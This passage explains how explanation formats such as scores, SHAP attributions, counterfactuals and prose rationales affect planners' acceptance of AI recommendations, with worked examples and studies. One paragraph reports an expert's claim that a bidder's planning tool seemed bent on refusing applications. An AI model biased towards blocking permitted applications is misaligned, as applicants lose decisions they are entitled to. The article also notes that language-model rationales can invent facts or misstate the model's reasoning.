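# How the format of an explanation affects whether public planners accept AI recommendations

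## What do public planners use AI recommendations for, and what counts as accepting one?

Public planners are officials who help towns, regions and states decide how to use land, where to put roads and schools, and how much capacity services need. They have used computer models for decades, mostly to forecast traffic and simulate land use. Newer AI systems can also recommend decisions, such as refusing a building extension, putting a charging station in a particular place, or allowing 300 dwellings on a site. Such a system can show the recommendation alone, list the factors behind it, or show what would have to change for the recommendation to differ. Designers choose among these formats, often hoping that a good explanation will make planners more willing to accept sound advice. Whether it does depends partly on what planners use AI for and partly on how an observer defines acceptance.

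### What planners decide, and who has the last word

Public planners make several kinds of decisions. A planner looking for a clinic or recycling depot site picks one from a shortlist. Someone drafting a land-use plan assigns zones and quantities, such as the number of homes to allow on a field. Transport planners choose among routes and timetables, permit officers approve or refuse applications (usually approving them with conditions), and service planners set the number of school places or nurses per shift. The kind of decision affects how acceptance is measured, because a permit officer can only follow a recommendation or depart from it, whereas a planner estimating the number of homes can move part of the way towards it.

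Planners often do not make the final decision. For a local plan or a large scheme, the planner writes a report with a recommendation and elected councillors vote on it. If the council refuses permission, the applicant can appeal to an inspector. An AI recommendation may therefore need the planner's agreement first, and the councillors must then agree with the planner's report. Here, "acceptance" means that the planner follows the AI recommendation in what they sign, whether that is a permission or advice to a committee.

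England has recently shortened this chain. Since 31 October 2026, council officers have generally had to decide householder applications (such as extensions and loft conversions), minor commercial development and housing schemes of up to nine dwellings on small sites, according to the law firm Lester Aldridge's *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026). Objections from neighbours or a request from a ward councillor no longer send such a case to committee. Larger applications also go to officers by default, and reach councillors only if a nominated officer and a nominated councillor agree that the case raises a locally significant issue or a significant planning matter. Some councils are refusing to amend their constitutions to match, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* (2026). The Local Government Association objected in *Review planning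 decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* that the rules risk eroding the democratic role of committees.

Householder cases made up 49% of the decisions that English district councils took in January to March 2026, according to the factsheet for the UK government's *Planning applications in England* (2026). Officers now decide these cases without councillors, so if an officer accepts an AI recommendation on a loft conversion, that counts as the council accepting it.

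### What planners use AI for now

Few studies have looked directly at how planners use AI. *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning* (Raymond, Nummi and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi survey conducted in Finland in April and May 2024. In a Delphi survey, respondents answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then discuss where they agree. The survey went to all 53 municipalities with more than 20,000 inhabitants and received 34 responses from 16 of them; 13 people joined the later focus group. Most respondents (79%) worked for city municipalities and 12% for private companies. Overall, 78% had never used AI in participatory planning, which gathers and weighs residents' views, and 42% had no experience with AI at all. Planners in general may have had even less experience, because invitees could pass the survey to a more interested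 colleague.

The planners who did use AI mostly used it for preparatory work. They summarised residents' feedback and analysed environmental and traffic data, with tools such as Autodesk Forma, which calculates wind, sunlight and noise for a proposed layout. They used ChatGPT for text and Stable Diffusion for pictures of how an area might look. Planners can judge how useful these outputs are, but the outputs seldom include a recommendation to accept.

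Respondents' ideas for future uses went further. Their most frequent suggestions included assessing and comparing plans and generating new planning proposals, both of which come close to recommending. Yet some respondents listed "making decisions" as an inappropriate use. Nearly all (97%) agreed that AI could help planners analyse participatory data, but only 51.5% agreed that it could help local decision makers reach informed decisions about land-use plans. Another 33.3% were neutral and 15.2% (about five people) disagreed. The survey is small and more than two years old, but it suggests that planners' doubts grow as AI gets closer to making the decision.

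Academic work on AI in planning is more ambitious than this and further from planners' daily work. Wang and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *AI for and in Urban Planning*, introduced nine articles in a thematic issue of the journal *Urban Planning*. Some describe models whose output a planner could act on. Forster and colleagues predict which areas suit nature-based solutions, such as planting for climate adaptation, and Hamdani and colleagues predict which public events suit a given square. Others simulate crowds under surveillance or analyse texts about heritage buildings. Wang and Yorke-Smith caution that current applications often handle incomplete data and the unpredictability of cities poorly. According to their summaries, the articles present, review or criticise systems, and none measures how often planners accept a system's recommendations.

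Case studies of electric transport planning in Austin, Texas, are closer to practice. Geospatial AI helped with choosing sites, generative models supplied broad estimates, and language models played through scenarios. A proposed site fully counts as a recommendation, but it needed checking against land-use data. The language models were also prone to inventing facts, so there were practical reasons to keep a human planner involved.

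Deelstra (2026), in *The Urban Professional in the Age of AI*, a collection of essays for practitioners, attributes the lag in routine use to procurement rules, IT security policies and legal departments that have no settled view on AI-assisted decisions. He cites an estimate, based mostly on American data, that AI could in theory speed up 89% of the tasks in legal occupations, while observed use covers 20.4%. He thinks the gap is probably wider in European municipalities, which is a reasonable guess, but he has no figure for planners.

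### Tools that recommend, and tools that do not

The clearest official examples from 2026 come from England. Extract, a government tool now available to every English council, turns old planning documents and maps, some with handwritten notes, into usable data. The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* estimates that it will save the average council about 255 hours of work. Planning Portal, the national application service, reported in *Planning news* (2025) that it was due to add AI to validation, the check that an application is complete, during 2026. Neither tool advises officers on whether to grant or refuse an application.

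Summarising tools lie in between. A summary can change a decision without recommending one, for example by leaving out the only good objection in forty letters. The Planning Inspectorate, whose inspectors hear appeals in England, seems alert to this. Haycock (2026) reports in *AI In Planning Casework* that since September 2026 councils and applicants who use AI to summarise representations must still supply the originals. No one can calculate an acceptance rate for a summary, so the rest of this discussion leaves these tools out.

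The government is developing PlanAssist with Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British firm Faculty, and began testing it in May 2026 with Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils under the name Augmented Planning Decisions. Official descriptions of how much the tool does vary with the audience. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a housing ministry post addressed to planners and residents, presents it as an administrative aid that sorts applications, finds policies and precedents, and flags constraints, leaving the officer to weigh one consideration against another. The UK government's press release describes an "initial assessment" for officers to consider. The developer's account, *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), is the most specific. It says the tool assesses compliance with policy in advance, summarises objections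 and drafts the final report, including the rationale and proposed conditions. The officer can edit every line and approve or reject the application.

A draft with a rationale and conditions is effectively a recommendation, since councils attach conditions only to permissions. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) relays a similar interpretation from the Telegraph, which described a tool that will suggest decisions on routine applications. So at least one public planning system now gives AI recommendations, with reasons in prose, to officers who have the power to decide.

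By the end of October the government had announced an expansion from three councils to fifteen, and Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, claimed a cut of up to 58% in the time officers spend assessing householder cases. *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, in the Spanish newspaper OKDiario, gives a figure closer to acceptance, reporting the company's claim that officers approved more than 70% of the system's reports without changes. The newspaper rightly adds that no one has published the number of cases or errors, that no independent evaluation exists, and that an unchanged report is not necessarily correct. Even if every report were correct, it would still be unclear what the 70% measures.

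### Acceptance, confidence and trust

Acceptance, called "adoption" in some studies, means that the user's final decision follows the AI recommendation. The PlanAssist figure is probably too low by this definition, because an officer who rewrites two paragraphs of the draft but grants permission as it proposed has accepted the recommendation. A report also contains several recommendations, and an officer may follow the draft on the outcome but strike out a condition about roof tiles. Researchers therefore have to specify beforehand which recommendations an officer must follow for the report to count as accepted.

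Reported confidence is how sure the user says they are of the final decision, usually on a rating scale. Trust is the user's attitude towards the system, meaning how competent they believe it is and how willing they are to depend on it. Acceptance, confidence and trust can each occur without the others, although people commonly assume that a planner who trusts the system will follow it and feel sure of the result. An officer with forty files to process may sign off a draft she has barely read, accepting the recommendation with little confidence in the decision and no particular trust in the system. Another officer may trust the system on most cases but overrule it on this one with great confidence, because he has visited the site and knows that the neighbour's only window faces the proposed wall.

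A planner's confidence can also change when her decision doesn't. Suppose she intends to grant permission and rates her confidence at 5 out of 7. The system recommends granting and gives tidy reasons, and she now rates it at 6. Researchers would see no effect of the explanation if they recorded only her decision, but would see a success if they recorded only her confidence. Neither measure would show whether she was right. That is a question of appropriate reliance, which means accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones.

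### Measuring acceptance

The simplest measure of acceptance is the share of recommendations that users follow. It is popular because an office can calculate it from its records. But it overstates the system's influence by counting recommendations that match what the planner would have decided anyway.

Planning permission shows how large this error can be. English district councils granted 87% of the applications they decided in January to March 2026, according to the UK government's quarterly statistics. If a program recommended "grant" every time and officers never looked at it, their decisions would still match its recommendations in 87% of cases. If it recommended granting a random 87% of applications, officers who ignored it would agree with it in about 77% of cases (0.87 × 0.87 for the grants, plus 0.13 × 0.13 for the refusals). The 87% covers all types of application, so the figure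 for house extensions alone may differ, but an agreement rate in the seventies or eighties can occur even when the program has no influence on officers.

Agreement with a recommended refusal is stronger evidence of acceptance than agreement with a recommended approval, because officers seldom refuse applications. *AI planning tool had ‘personality' bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026) reports remarks that Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, made to a London Assembly committee. Kiely said he had advised a company bidding for the government contract, and that its system seemed to look for a problem in each application so that it could refuse it. He based this on three or four applications and did not say that the system was PlanAssist. If officers had followed such a tool, it would have been hard to attribute their refusals to habit.

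Researchers can better measure a recommendation's influence by asking for the planner's own decision first, then showing the recommendation and asking again. The switch share is the proportion of initial disagreements in which the planner changes to the AI's option. In a hypothetical set of 100 applications, a planner's first view matches the AI's in 80 and differs in 20. With the recommendation alone, she switches in 5 of the 20; with an explanation, she switches in 10. If she keeps her first view wherever it already matched, the explanation raises the share of recommendations followed only from 85% to 90%, but doubles the switch share from 25% to 50%. Because the switch share uses only 20 of the 100 cases, a few unusual ones can change it considerably. It also misses planners who initially agreed with the AI and then moved away, perhaps because the explanation revealed a bad reason for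 the recommendation.

For quantities, psychologists who study advice-taking use the weight of advice, which gives the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a planner estimates that a site can take 200 dwellings, the AI recommends 300, and she settles on 260. She has moved 60 of a possible 100, so the weight is 60/100 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway towards it, and 1 that she adopted it fully. If she had already estimated 300 before seeing the advice, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. The weight can also be misleading when the first estimate is close to the advice. A planner who starts at 290, is advised 300 and ends at 310 gets a weight of 2, though she moved by only 20 dwellings. Researchers therefore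 often drop such cases or cap the values at 0 and 1, and the choice can change the average. A high weight also doesn't mean a better plan. If the site can actually take 210 dwellings, moving from 200 to 260 made the first planner's estimate less accurate.

Both the switch share and the weight of advice require planners to answer before they see the recommendation. Ordinary office work does not record such an answer, since an officer may open a file and find a finished draft already there. Asking for a first answer may also affect the final decision, because people may defend what they have just written down. An experimenter can avoid this by randomly assigning some planners to decide the same cases without the AI. If 90% of planners who see the recommendation choose the recommended option, and 84% of those who do not see it choose the same one, the recommendation raised the share by about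 six percentage points.

Random assignment also makes the simple agreement rate usable for comparing explanation formats. If two groups of planners receive the same cases and recommendations, and only the explanation differs, then decisions that would have matched the recommendation anyway should be about equally common in both groups and cancel out when the two rates are compared. High agreement still limits how large a difference the comparison can show. If planners already agree with the AI in 90% of cases, even a very persuasive explanation can increase agreement only in the other 10%.

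## What does each explanation format tell a planner?

Suppose a health authority has a shortlist of sites for a new clinic. A model scores each site out of 100, based on population density and patients' average travel time, and recommends those that score above 70. A real model would use dozens of inputs, but using two keeps the arithmetic short. The site on Mill Road scores 78. The planner who approves the choice may see the score alone or with one of several kinds of explanation, each of which lets her check something different.

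### The score, with or without a stated certainty

In the prediction-only format, the planner sees only "78, recommended". She can compare Mill Road with the other sites and see that it clears the threshold by eight points. But if she disagrees, she can't tell whether the model relied on an old travel survey or gives density more weight than she would.

Some systems also show how certain the model is, for example "78, with an 80% range of 66 to 90". The range extends below 70, so the recommendation now looks less firm. Developers can calculate such ranges by conformal prediction. They run the trained model on cases it has not seen, record how far its predictions miss, and make the range wide enough to cover the actual result about 80% of the time. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, a preprint on insurance pricing, point out that this 80% coverage holds on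 average across a population. Ranges that cover the actual result at 80% of sites overall could do so at a much smaller share of sites on the rural fringe, where the model had few examples to learn from.

The method also needs an actual result to compare with the prediction. If the score forecasts something that people later count, such as patients registered in the first year, developers can check how often the results fall within the predicted ranges. They can't do this for a general suitability score, so the planner has reason to question what the 80% means.

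A system's certainty and the reasons for its advice are different information, and designers can offer either without the other. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study with 16 participants, examined them separately. One part covered how a prototype displayed the uncertainty of its forecasts, and the other covered whether its advice about shift plans came with an explanation. A forecast range describes the system's certainty, which may differ a good deal from the planner's reported confidence in her own decision.

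### Feature attribution: dividing up the score

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a score. SHAP, the best-known method, uses Lloyd Shapley's rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between Mill Road's score and a baseline, the score of a typical site.

Suppose a typical site scores 50. With Mill Road's density and a typical travel time, the score is 62. With Mill Road's travel time and a typical density, it is 58. With both, it is 78. Density alone adds 12 points and travel time alone adds 8, but together they add 28 rather than 20. The extra 8 points appear only when both inputs are favourable, so it isn't obvious which input to credit for them. They may arise because a dense neighbourhood is worth more to a clinic that people can reach quickly.

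Shapley's method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Density contributes 12 points if it goes in before travel time (62 − 50) and 20 if it goes in after (78 − 58), so its average is 16. Travel time contributes 8 if it goes in first and 16 if it goes in second, so its average is 12. The two averages sum to 28, the total gain over the baseline, and each input gets half of the 8 joint points.

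For any number of inputs n, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a group of inputs without i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the score when the model has the site's real values only for the inputs in S. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and both fractions equal ½, so density's share is ½ × 12 + ½ × 20 = 16. Each added input doubles the number of combinations (ten inputs have 1,024), so software often estimates the shares.

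The planner can use the list to spot an input that carries more weight than it should. If distance from the council offices had added 15 points, she would want to know why. But the shares depend on the baseline. If the baseline were a shortlist with an average score of 70, there would be only 8 points to divide among Mill Road's inputs, and the ranking of the inputs might change too. The entry "density +16" also doesn't show how many points Mill Road would lose with a thousand fewer residents nearby, and the list doesn't show how much longer the journey could take before the model stopped recommending the site.

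### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation tells a planner what would have changed the recommendation, for example, "If the average journey had taken 16 minutes instead of 12, the system would not have recommended Mill Road." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the format for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. They wanted to help people affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or obtain a better one next time, without the company having to disclose how its model works. A planner makes the decision herself, so she mainly uses a counterfactual to test the recommendation. If four more minutes would rule out Mill Road and the travel data ignore school-run traffic, she has a good reason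 to check the data.

Software finds counterfactuals by searching. Fernandes Machado and Huang write the search as a minimisation, which in simplified form is:

minimise: gap(h(x′), target) + C × distance(x′, x)

Here x is the existing site, x′ is an altered version, and h(x′) is the model's score for that version. The gap is zero once the score falls in the target range, which for Mill Road means 70 or below. C sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The search only needs to try inputs and read the scores, so it works even when nobody can follow the model's internal calculations.

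To see it at work, suppose that Mill Road has 6,000 residents per square kilometre and a 12-minute journey, while a typical site has 3,000 and 20 minutes. One rule that reproduces all four scores is:

score = 50 + 12d + 8t + 8dt

The value d runs from 0 at typical density to 1 at Mill Road's density, and t does the same for travel time. If density stays at 6,000, the score drops to 70 when the journey reaches 16 minutes. If the journey stays at 12 minutes, the score drops to 70 when density falls to 4,800. Smaller changes to both also bring the score down to about 70, since 5,300 residents and 14 minutes give 69.8.

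All three are correct counterfactuals, and which one is "smallest" depends on how the designer measures change. Four minutes and 1,200 residents are in different units, so the search has to put them on a common scale. It can express each as a fraction of the gap between Mill Road and the typical site, which makes the change in travel time 0.5 and the change in density 0.4. If the designer adds the two parts of the mixed change together, it comes to 0.48, and the change in density alone is the smallest. If the designer uses straight-line distance instead (the square root of the sum of squares), the mixed change is 0.34 and becomes the smallest. The planner sees a single sentence about minutes or residents and cannot tell that a different formula would have produced a different one.

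Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that giving people several varied counterfactuals will often help. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual explanations for deep learning-based traffic forecasting*, did this for a model that predicts road speeds. Their search aims to reach the target speed, stay close to the original inputs, change few of them, and keep the result plausible. These aims can conflict, so the search returns a set of answers that balance them differently instead of combining the aims into one score.

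### Limits on what may change

Limits on the search matter most when a site has failed. Station Yard has the same density as Mill Road but a 20-minute journey, so it scores 62. It would pass with a journey of under 16 minutes or a density above 8,000. The planner can ask the transport authority for a bus route, but she can't add another 2,000 residents per square kilometre, which a search without limits might still suggest.

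Designers can prevent this by locking some inputs. Wang and colleagues let users restrict the direction in which an input may move, and give some changes more weight than others. Permitted changes can still conflict. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) warns that some combinations of values are technically valid but incompatible in practice, and that a counterfactual can look absurd to the person receiving it. For example, it might suggest a five-minute journey across a river with no bridge. The paper proposes an interactive display called Feature Space Navigator, in which users explore which inputs would produce the result they want. The display has not yet been tested in a user study.

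Locking an input keeps it out of a counterfactual explanation, however strongly it affects the score. This drawback matters more to planners than to applicants, because planners are responsible for noticing problems with the model. If the clinic model marked sites down for having many elderly residents nearby, a counterfactual that treated age as unchangeable would hide this from the planner, while an attribution would show it. A search designed to give residents practical advice can therefore be a poor tool for checking a model, and an office may need a separate set of limits for each purpose.

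### What an interval adds

With a journey of just under 16 minutes, Station Yard only just passes. If the new bus takes 15.9 minutes but the true density is 5,800 rather than 6,000, the score is about 69 and the site fails again. An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper bound for each input instead of a single value. For Station Yard, it might give a journey of 8 to 14 minutes and a density of 5,500 to 6,500. Every combination within those bounds scores at least 71, so the planner can see how much error in the data, or delay to the bus, is possible without the site failing.

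The interval marks a safe area but does not describe what lies outside it, so a planner could easily misread its bounds as the limits of what works. A 15-minute journey at a density of 6,000 lies outside the interval but still scores 72.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested whether explanations help people learn how a model behaves. Their 236 online participants estimated house prices with an AI's help and received no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. They then guessed what the AI would predict for new houses. The groups did not differ significantly on this task. An explanation can make one case clearer without teaching the user how the model will treat the next, which is discouraging if planners are supposed to learn how a system behaves by reading its explanations.

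### Attribution and counterfactual on the same case

Fernandes Machado and Huang applied both formats to a Florida homeowner with flood insurance. Their model predicted a loss ratio (damage as a share of insured value) of 0.40, and they looked for changes that would bring it below 0.36. The house had a crawlspace below ground, was not raised above flood level, and had contents only on the lowest floor. Six of the ten largest SHAP entries concerned things the owner could not change, such as the building's age, or could not know before a flood, such as the cause of damage. The other four summed to about −0.002. In the counterfactual search, raising the building was enough by itself to cut the predicted ratio to 0.27, but someone reading only the SHAP list would conclude that the owner had almost nothing to gain.

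The two results are compatible because SHAP measures contributions against the average prediction, about 0.32, whereas the counterfactual compares the house with an altered version of itself. The paper presents this comparison, which covers one policyholder, as illustrative, but the reason the results differ applies to any model, including the one scoring clinics.

The counterfactual also had a weakness, because the change it proposed might not meet the target. Even if the owner raised the building, the upper end of the model's 80% range would be 0.51, well above the target and above the original prediction. In a larger test on synthetic data about drivers, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the changes proposed by four search methods met the target at the upper end of the range. So a planner who gets a counterfactual should also ask how certain the new prediction is. For example, if a 15-minute journey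 would raise Station Yard's predicted score to 72, but the range runs from 58 to 86, the prediction is weak grounds for buying a bus.

In *An AI-driven framework for rapid and localized optimizations of urban open spaces*, for example, Eshraghi, Nikkhah Dehnavi and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,152 city blocks typical of Tehran, each with a park. They trained a model to predict how much sky is visible from the park, which affects heat and sunlight. The inputs included the height and distance of the surrounding buildings in eight directions. SHAP ranked the area of the park, the width of the buildings, and the heights of the buildings to the east and west among the most important inputs.

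The counterfactual search then held park area and building width fixed, because planners can't easily change them in an existing neighbourhood, so it could change only heights and distances. Someone who read the SHAP ranking as a list of things to do would have started with inputs that the search held fixed.

For a park of 292 square metres among seven buildings, the search returned five strategies in about a minute. One moved the southern building 22 metres further away, which increased visible sky by 4 percentage points. Another removed five storeys from the eastern building and six from the western one, which increased it by 12 points. For a different block, where the aim was to improve views of the park, some strategies moved the southeastern building closer and others moved it further away.

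Eshraghi and colleagues checked the suggestions by simulating the altered blocks, and the average error ranged from about 4% to 6% across ten layouts. The strategy with the smallest gain, 2 points, is therefore hard to tell from no gain. According to the study's table, the western building has five storeys, but two of the five strategies remove more than that. The method is also meant for existing streets, where the suggestion to move a building 22 metres would mean demolishing it. A planner would immediately reject these suggestions, which is arguably a point in favour of the format, since an attribution would have given her nothing so concrete to reject. The researchers did not test whether planners found either format useful.

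### Similar past cases

A system can also justify its score by showing comparable cases. For Mill Road, it might show three existing clinics with similar densities and journey times, and how many patients each attracted. Planners already argue from precedent, so the format should feel familiar. It also provides evidence of what happened at real places, which the other formats lack.

*A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that explanations by example, other than counterfactuals, don't show how a case would have to differ to get another prediction. A planner shown only similar sites therefore can't tell what would change the recommendation. The comparison also depends on how the software defines similarity. Two sites can match on density and travel time but differ in the one respect that matters locally, such as a large surgery next door. The examples are also a selective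 sample, because the authority only knows how clinics performed where it built them.

WhatIf, which Fernandes Machado and Huang included in their comparison, combines past cases with counterfactuals. It searches the model's training data for the closest real cases whose predictions fall in the target range. For Station Yard, it would return a similar site that scored above 70. Because that combination of values comes from a real site, it can't be absurd in the way an invented one can. But WhatIf can never return an arrangement that no one has tried.

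### Written rationales

The last format is prose, such as the draft reasons that England's PlanAssist prepares for planning officers. For the clinic, it might read, "Mill Road serves a densely populated area within easy reach of most patients, and would relieve pressure on the existing surgery." A planner can paste this into a report, but could hardly do that with a bar chart of Shapley values. Prose can also be used to cite policies and weigh one consideration against another.

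But the model has only two inputs, and the existing surgery is not one of them. The remark about relieving pressure may be true, and even a good argument for the site, but it did not affect the score of 78. The likelihood of such additions depends on how the prose is produced. A template that turns the two Shapley values into sentences can't mention a surgery. A language model that is given the score and a description of the site, and told to justify the recommendation, can use anything in the description or its training. If a language model also made the recommendation, there may be no separate calculation to check the prose against.

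### Mistaking the model for the world

Every format so far describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, which people easily mistake for a description of how the world works. Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual requires no causal knowledge. In their example, someone trusts a person because he is a Capricorn. Her belief makes it true that she would not have trusted him under another star sign, whether or not star signs affect trustworthiness.

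In *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Post-hoc Explanations*, Zhai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to infer land use across London from bus, Underground and shared-bicycle journeys. They then used counterfactuals to find the smallest changes in the input that would lead the model to predict an ideal mix of uses. This helps show how an area's journey data differs from what the model associates with the ideal. But crowded buses at rush hour are largely a result of people living or working nearby, so a planner who took the counterfactual as an instruction and changed the bus timetable might produce the right journey data without adding any shops or offices.

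In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people make this mistake. They asked 93 online participants in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also received a counterfactual for each of nine factors, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse, or if he had owned an office plant. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a raise.

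Participants who saw counterfactuals were more willing to recommend acting on the factors than those in either of the other groups. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than participants who saw only the AI's prediction did. The counterfactuals seem to have changed which actions people thought would work, but not which factors they thought were correlated with salary. The groups' recommendations did not differ significantly for education and employment sector, which most people already regard as causes of pay.

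In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations describe those correlations, not causes. With the note, recommendations in the counterfactual group fell to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction. A sentence or two is an easy remedy, but the experiment measured its effect within a few minutes of reading, and officers who see the same note on every file may stop reading it.

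The participants were lay people, and the effect in the first experiment was fairly small. Planners know that office plants don't raise salaries, and would probably resist a similarly implausible claim about clinics. It is harder to resist a causal story that is plausible but unchecked, and these are common in planning. Tešić and Hahn did not test attributions, so their experiments give no reason to think attributions are safer. An attribution such as "Travel time +12" can suggest a cause just as a counterfactual such as "if the journey had taken 16 minutes" can.

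### Mistaking a fluent rationale for a faithful one

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. Faithfulness doesn't depend on how well the explanation reads or whether the recommendation is right, and a planner can't judge it from the text alone. For example, the sentence about the existing surgery is as well written as the rest of the rationale and more persuasive than most of it.

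Counterfactuals have an advantage here because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered inputs and see whether the output changes. Wang and colleagues note that when a complex model is explained by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour, the simpler model is easier to read but loses some accuracy. A counterfactual avoids this loss because it comes from the original model.

The Florida house shows how much freedom this leaves a writer, whether a person or a machine. Besides SHAP, Fernandes Machado and Huang used LIME, a method that makes small changes to a case and fits a simple linear model to the results. LIME gave the crawlspace a weight of 0.19, more than 17 times that of any other feature, and did not include the building's elevation in its top ten. SHAP did include elevation, and gave the crawlspace only 0.018, less than the building's age. The two methods measure somewhat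 different things, so neither is necessarily wrong. But a language model that turned the SHAP list into prose would write about an ageing building on low ground, while one given the LIME list would write about a crawlspace. Either paragraph would sound like the reason for the prediction, and the homeowner would have no cause to suspect that another version existed.

A planner can test a scoring model's written rationale one claim at a time by changing the fact each claim cites and rerunning the model to see whether the score changes. Lengthening Mill Road's journey to 17 minutes lowers its score from 78 to 68, so the claim about easy reach passes. Deleting the existing surgery from the description leaves the score at 78, so the claim about the surgery fails.

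The test is harder to apply when a language model drafts both the recommendation and the reasons from a whole application. Someone can remove a neighbour's objection described as decisive in the draft and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, either the objection was not decisive or another reason was strong enough without it. Telling these apart takes further runs with other parts of the file removed. The model may also word its answer differently each time, even when the file is unchanged. An officer with forty cases will not do all this, so the system has to be checked on a sample of real applications before the council buys it.

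## Does the format change how often people accept AI recommendations?

Most participants in the controlled experiments on this question were not planners. They included paid online participants, employees choosing pension investments and clinicians choosing prescriptions. Adding an explanation to a bare recommendation raised acceptance slightly in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. There is even less evidence that one format gains more acceptance than another. The strongest result favours interval counterfactuals, but it comes from a single experiment, and the effect disappeared when participants lacked some of the facts.

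An office needs experiments that compare explanations with the prediction-only format if it is deciding whether to pay for explanations, and experiments that compare formats with each other if it has to give explanations anyway. Several studies make only one of these comparisons.

### Accuracy with and without an explanation

The largest pool of results comes from Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). It combines 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between two options. In one comparison, with 7,706 participants, people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation performed 0.09 standard deviations better on average than people who saw a prediction without one (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage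 points, that is an average gain of about one percentage point.

Haag found a much larger effect, 0.52 (interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants), when comparing explained AI advice with no AI help. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

These figures measure task performance, the share of decisions that people got right, and can't be used to measure acceptance. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two options. Without an explanation, people follow it in 64 of the 80 cases where it is right and 8 of the 20 where it is wrong. They accept 72 recommendations and get 76 cases right, because they also reject 12 wrong recommendations. With an explanation, they follow it in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and 16 of the 20 where it is wrong. They now accept 88 recommendations but still get 76 cases right, so Haag's measure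 would not change.

Even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning how far its flaws might have distorted the results, using a standard checklist that covers, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias (interval −0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in those that raised some concerns (−0.04 to 0.25), and 0.28 in those with a high risk (0.11 to 0.45). These differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Haag also calls the 0.11 estimate significant, although its interval includes zero.

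Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, even the top of that interval corresponds to less than two percentage points.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similarly modest gain. Explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, or 2.1 percentage points in one pair of conditions and 3.8 in another. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, meaning no effect, to 1.33. The reported p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test.

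### Written explanations against a bare recommendation

Acceptance rose in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants judged cases from a census dataset or a student dataset with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The experiment covered 6,400 decisions, 20 from each of 320 participants, as inferred from its statistics.

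Participants who read the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). The increase with the mildly persuasive version was close to significant (p < 0.09). Acceptance then declined as the text grew more persuasive, perhaps because readers found the extreme version unconvincing. The effect was small: the condition explained about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups.

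This experiment is a reasonable guide to tools such as PlanAssist that give their reasons in prose, although its participants weren't deciding planning applications. It suggests that plain reasons can increase acceptance a little, but gives less support to the idea that more forceful prose would increase it further.

The result was less clear when people could partly follow the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 400 employed adults in South Korea who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Some may have been civil servants, since the recruitment rules allowed them, but they were making a personal decision, not a public one. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their choices. They received a bonus that depended on how the chosen portfolio performed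 in a simulation.

The researchers randomly gave half the participants an aggressive recommendation and the other half a conservative one. Within each half, they gave some participants the recommended percentages alone and others the percentages with a short written rationale. To measure influence, they placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = [(A − C) · (p − C)] / ‖A − C‖²

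Here A and C are the lists of percentages in the aggressive and conservative recommendations, and p is the participant's own list. The dot means multiplying the two differences for each product and adding up the results. The conservative recommendation has position 0 and the aggressive one position 1. The "pass-through" is the difference between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for where participants started.

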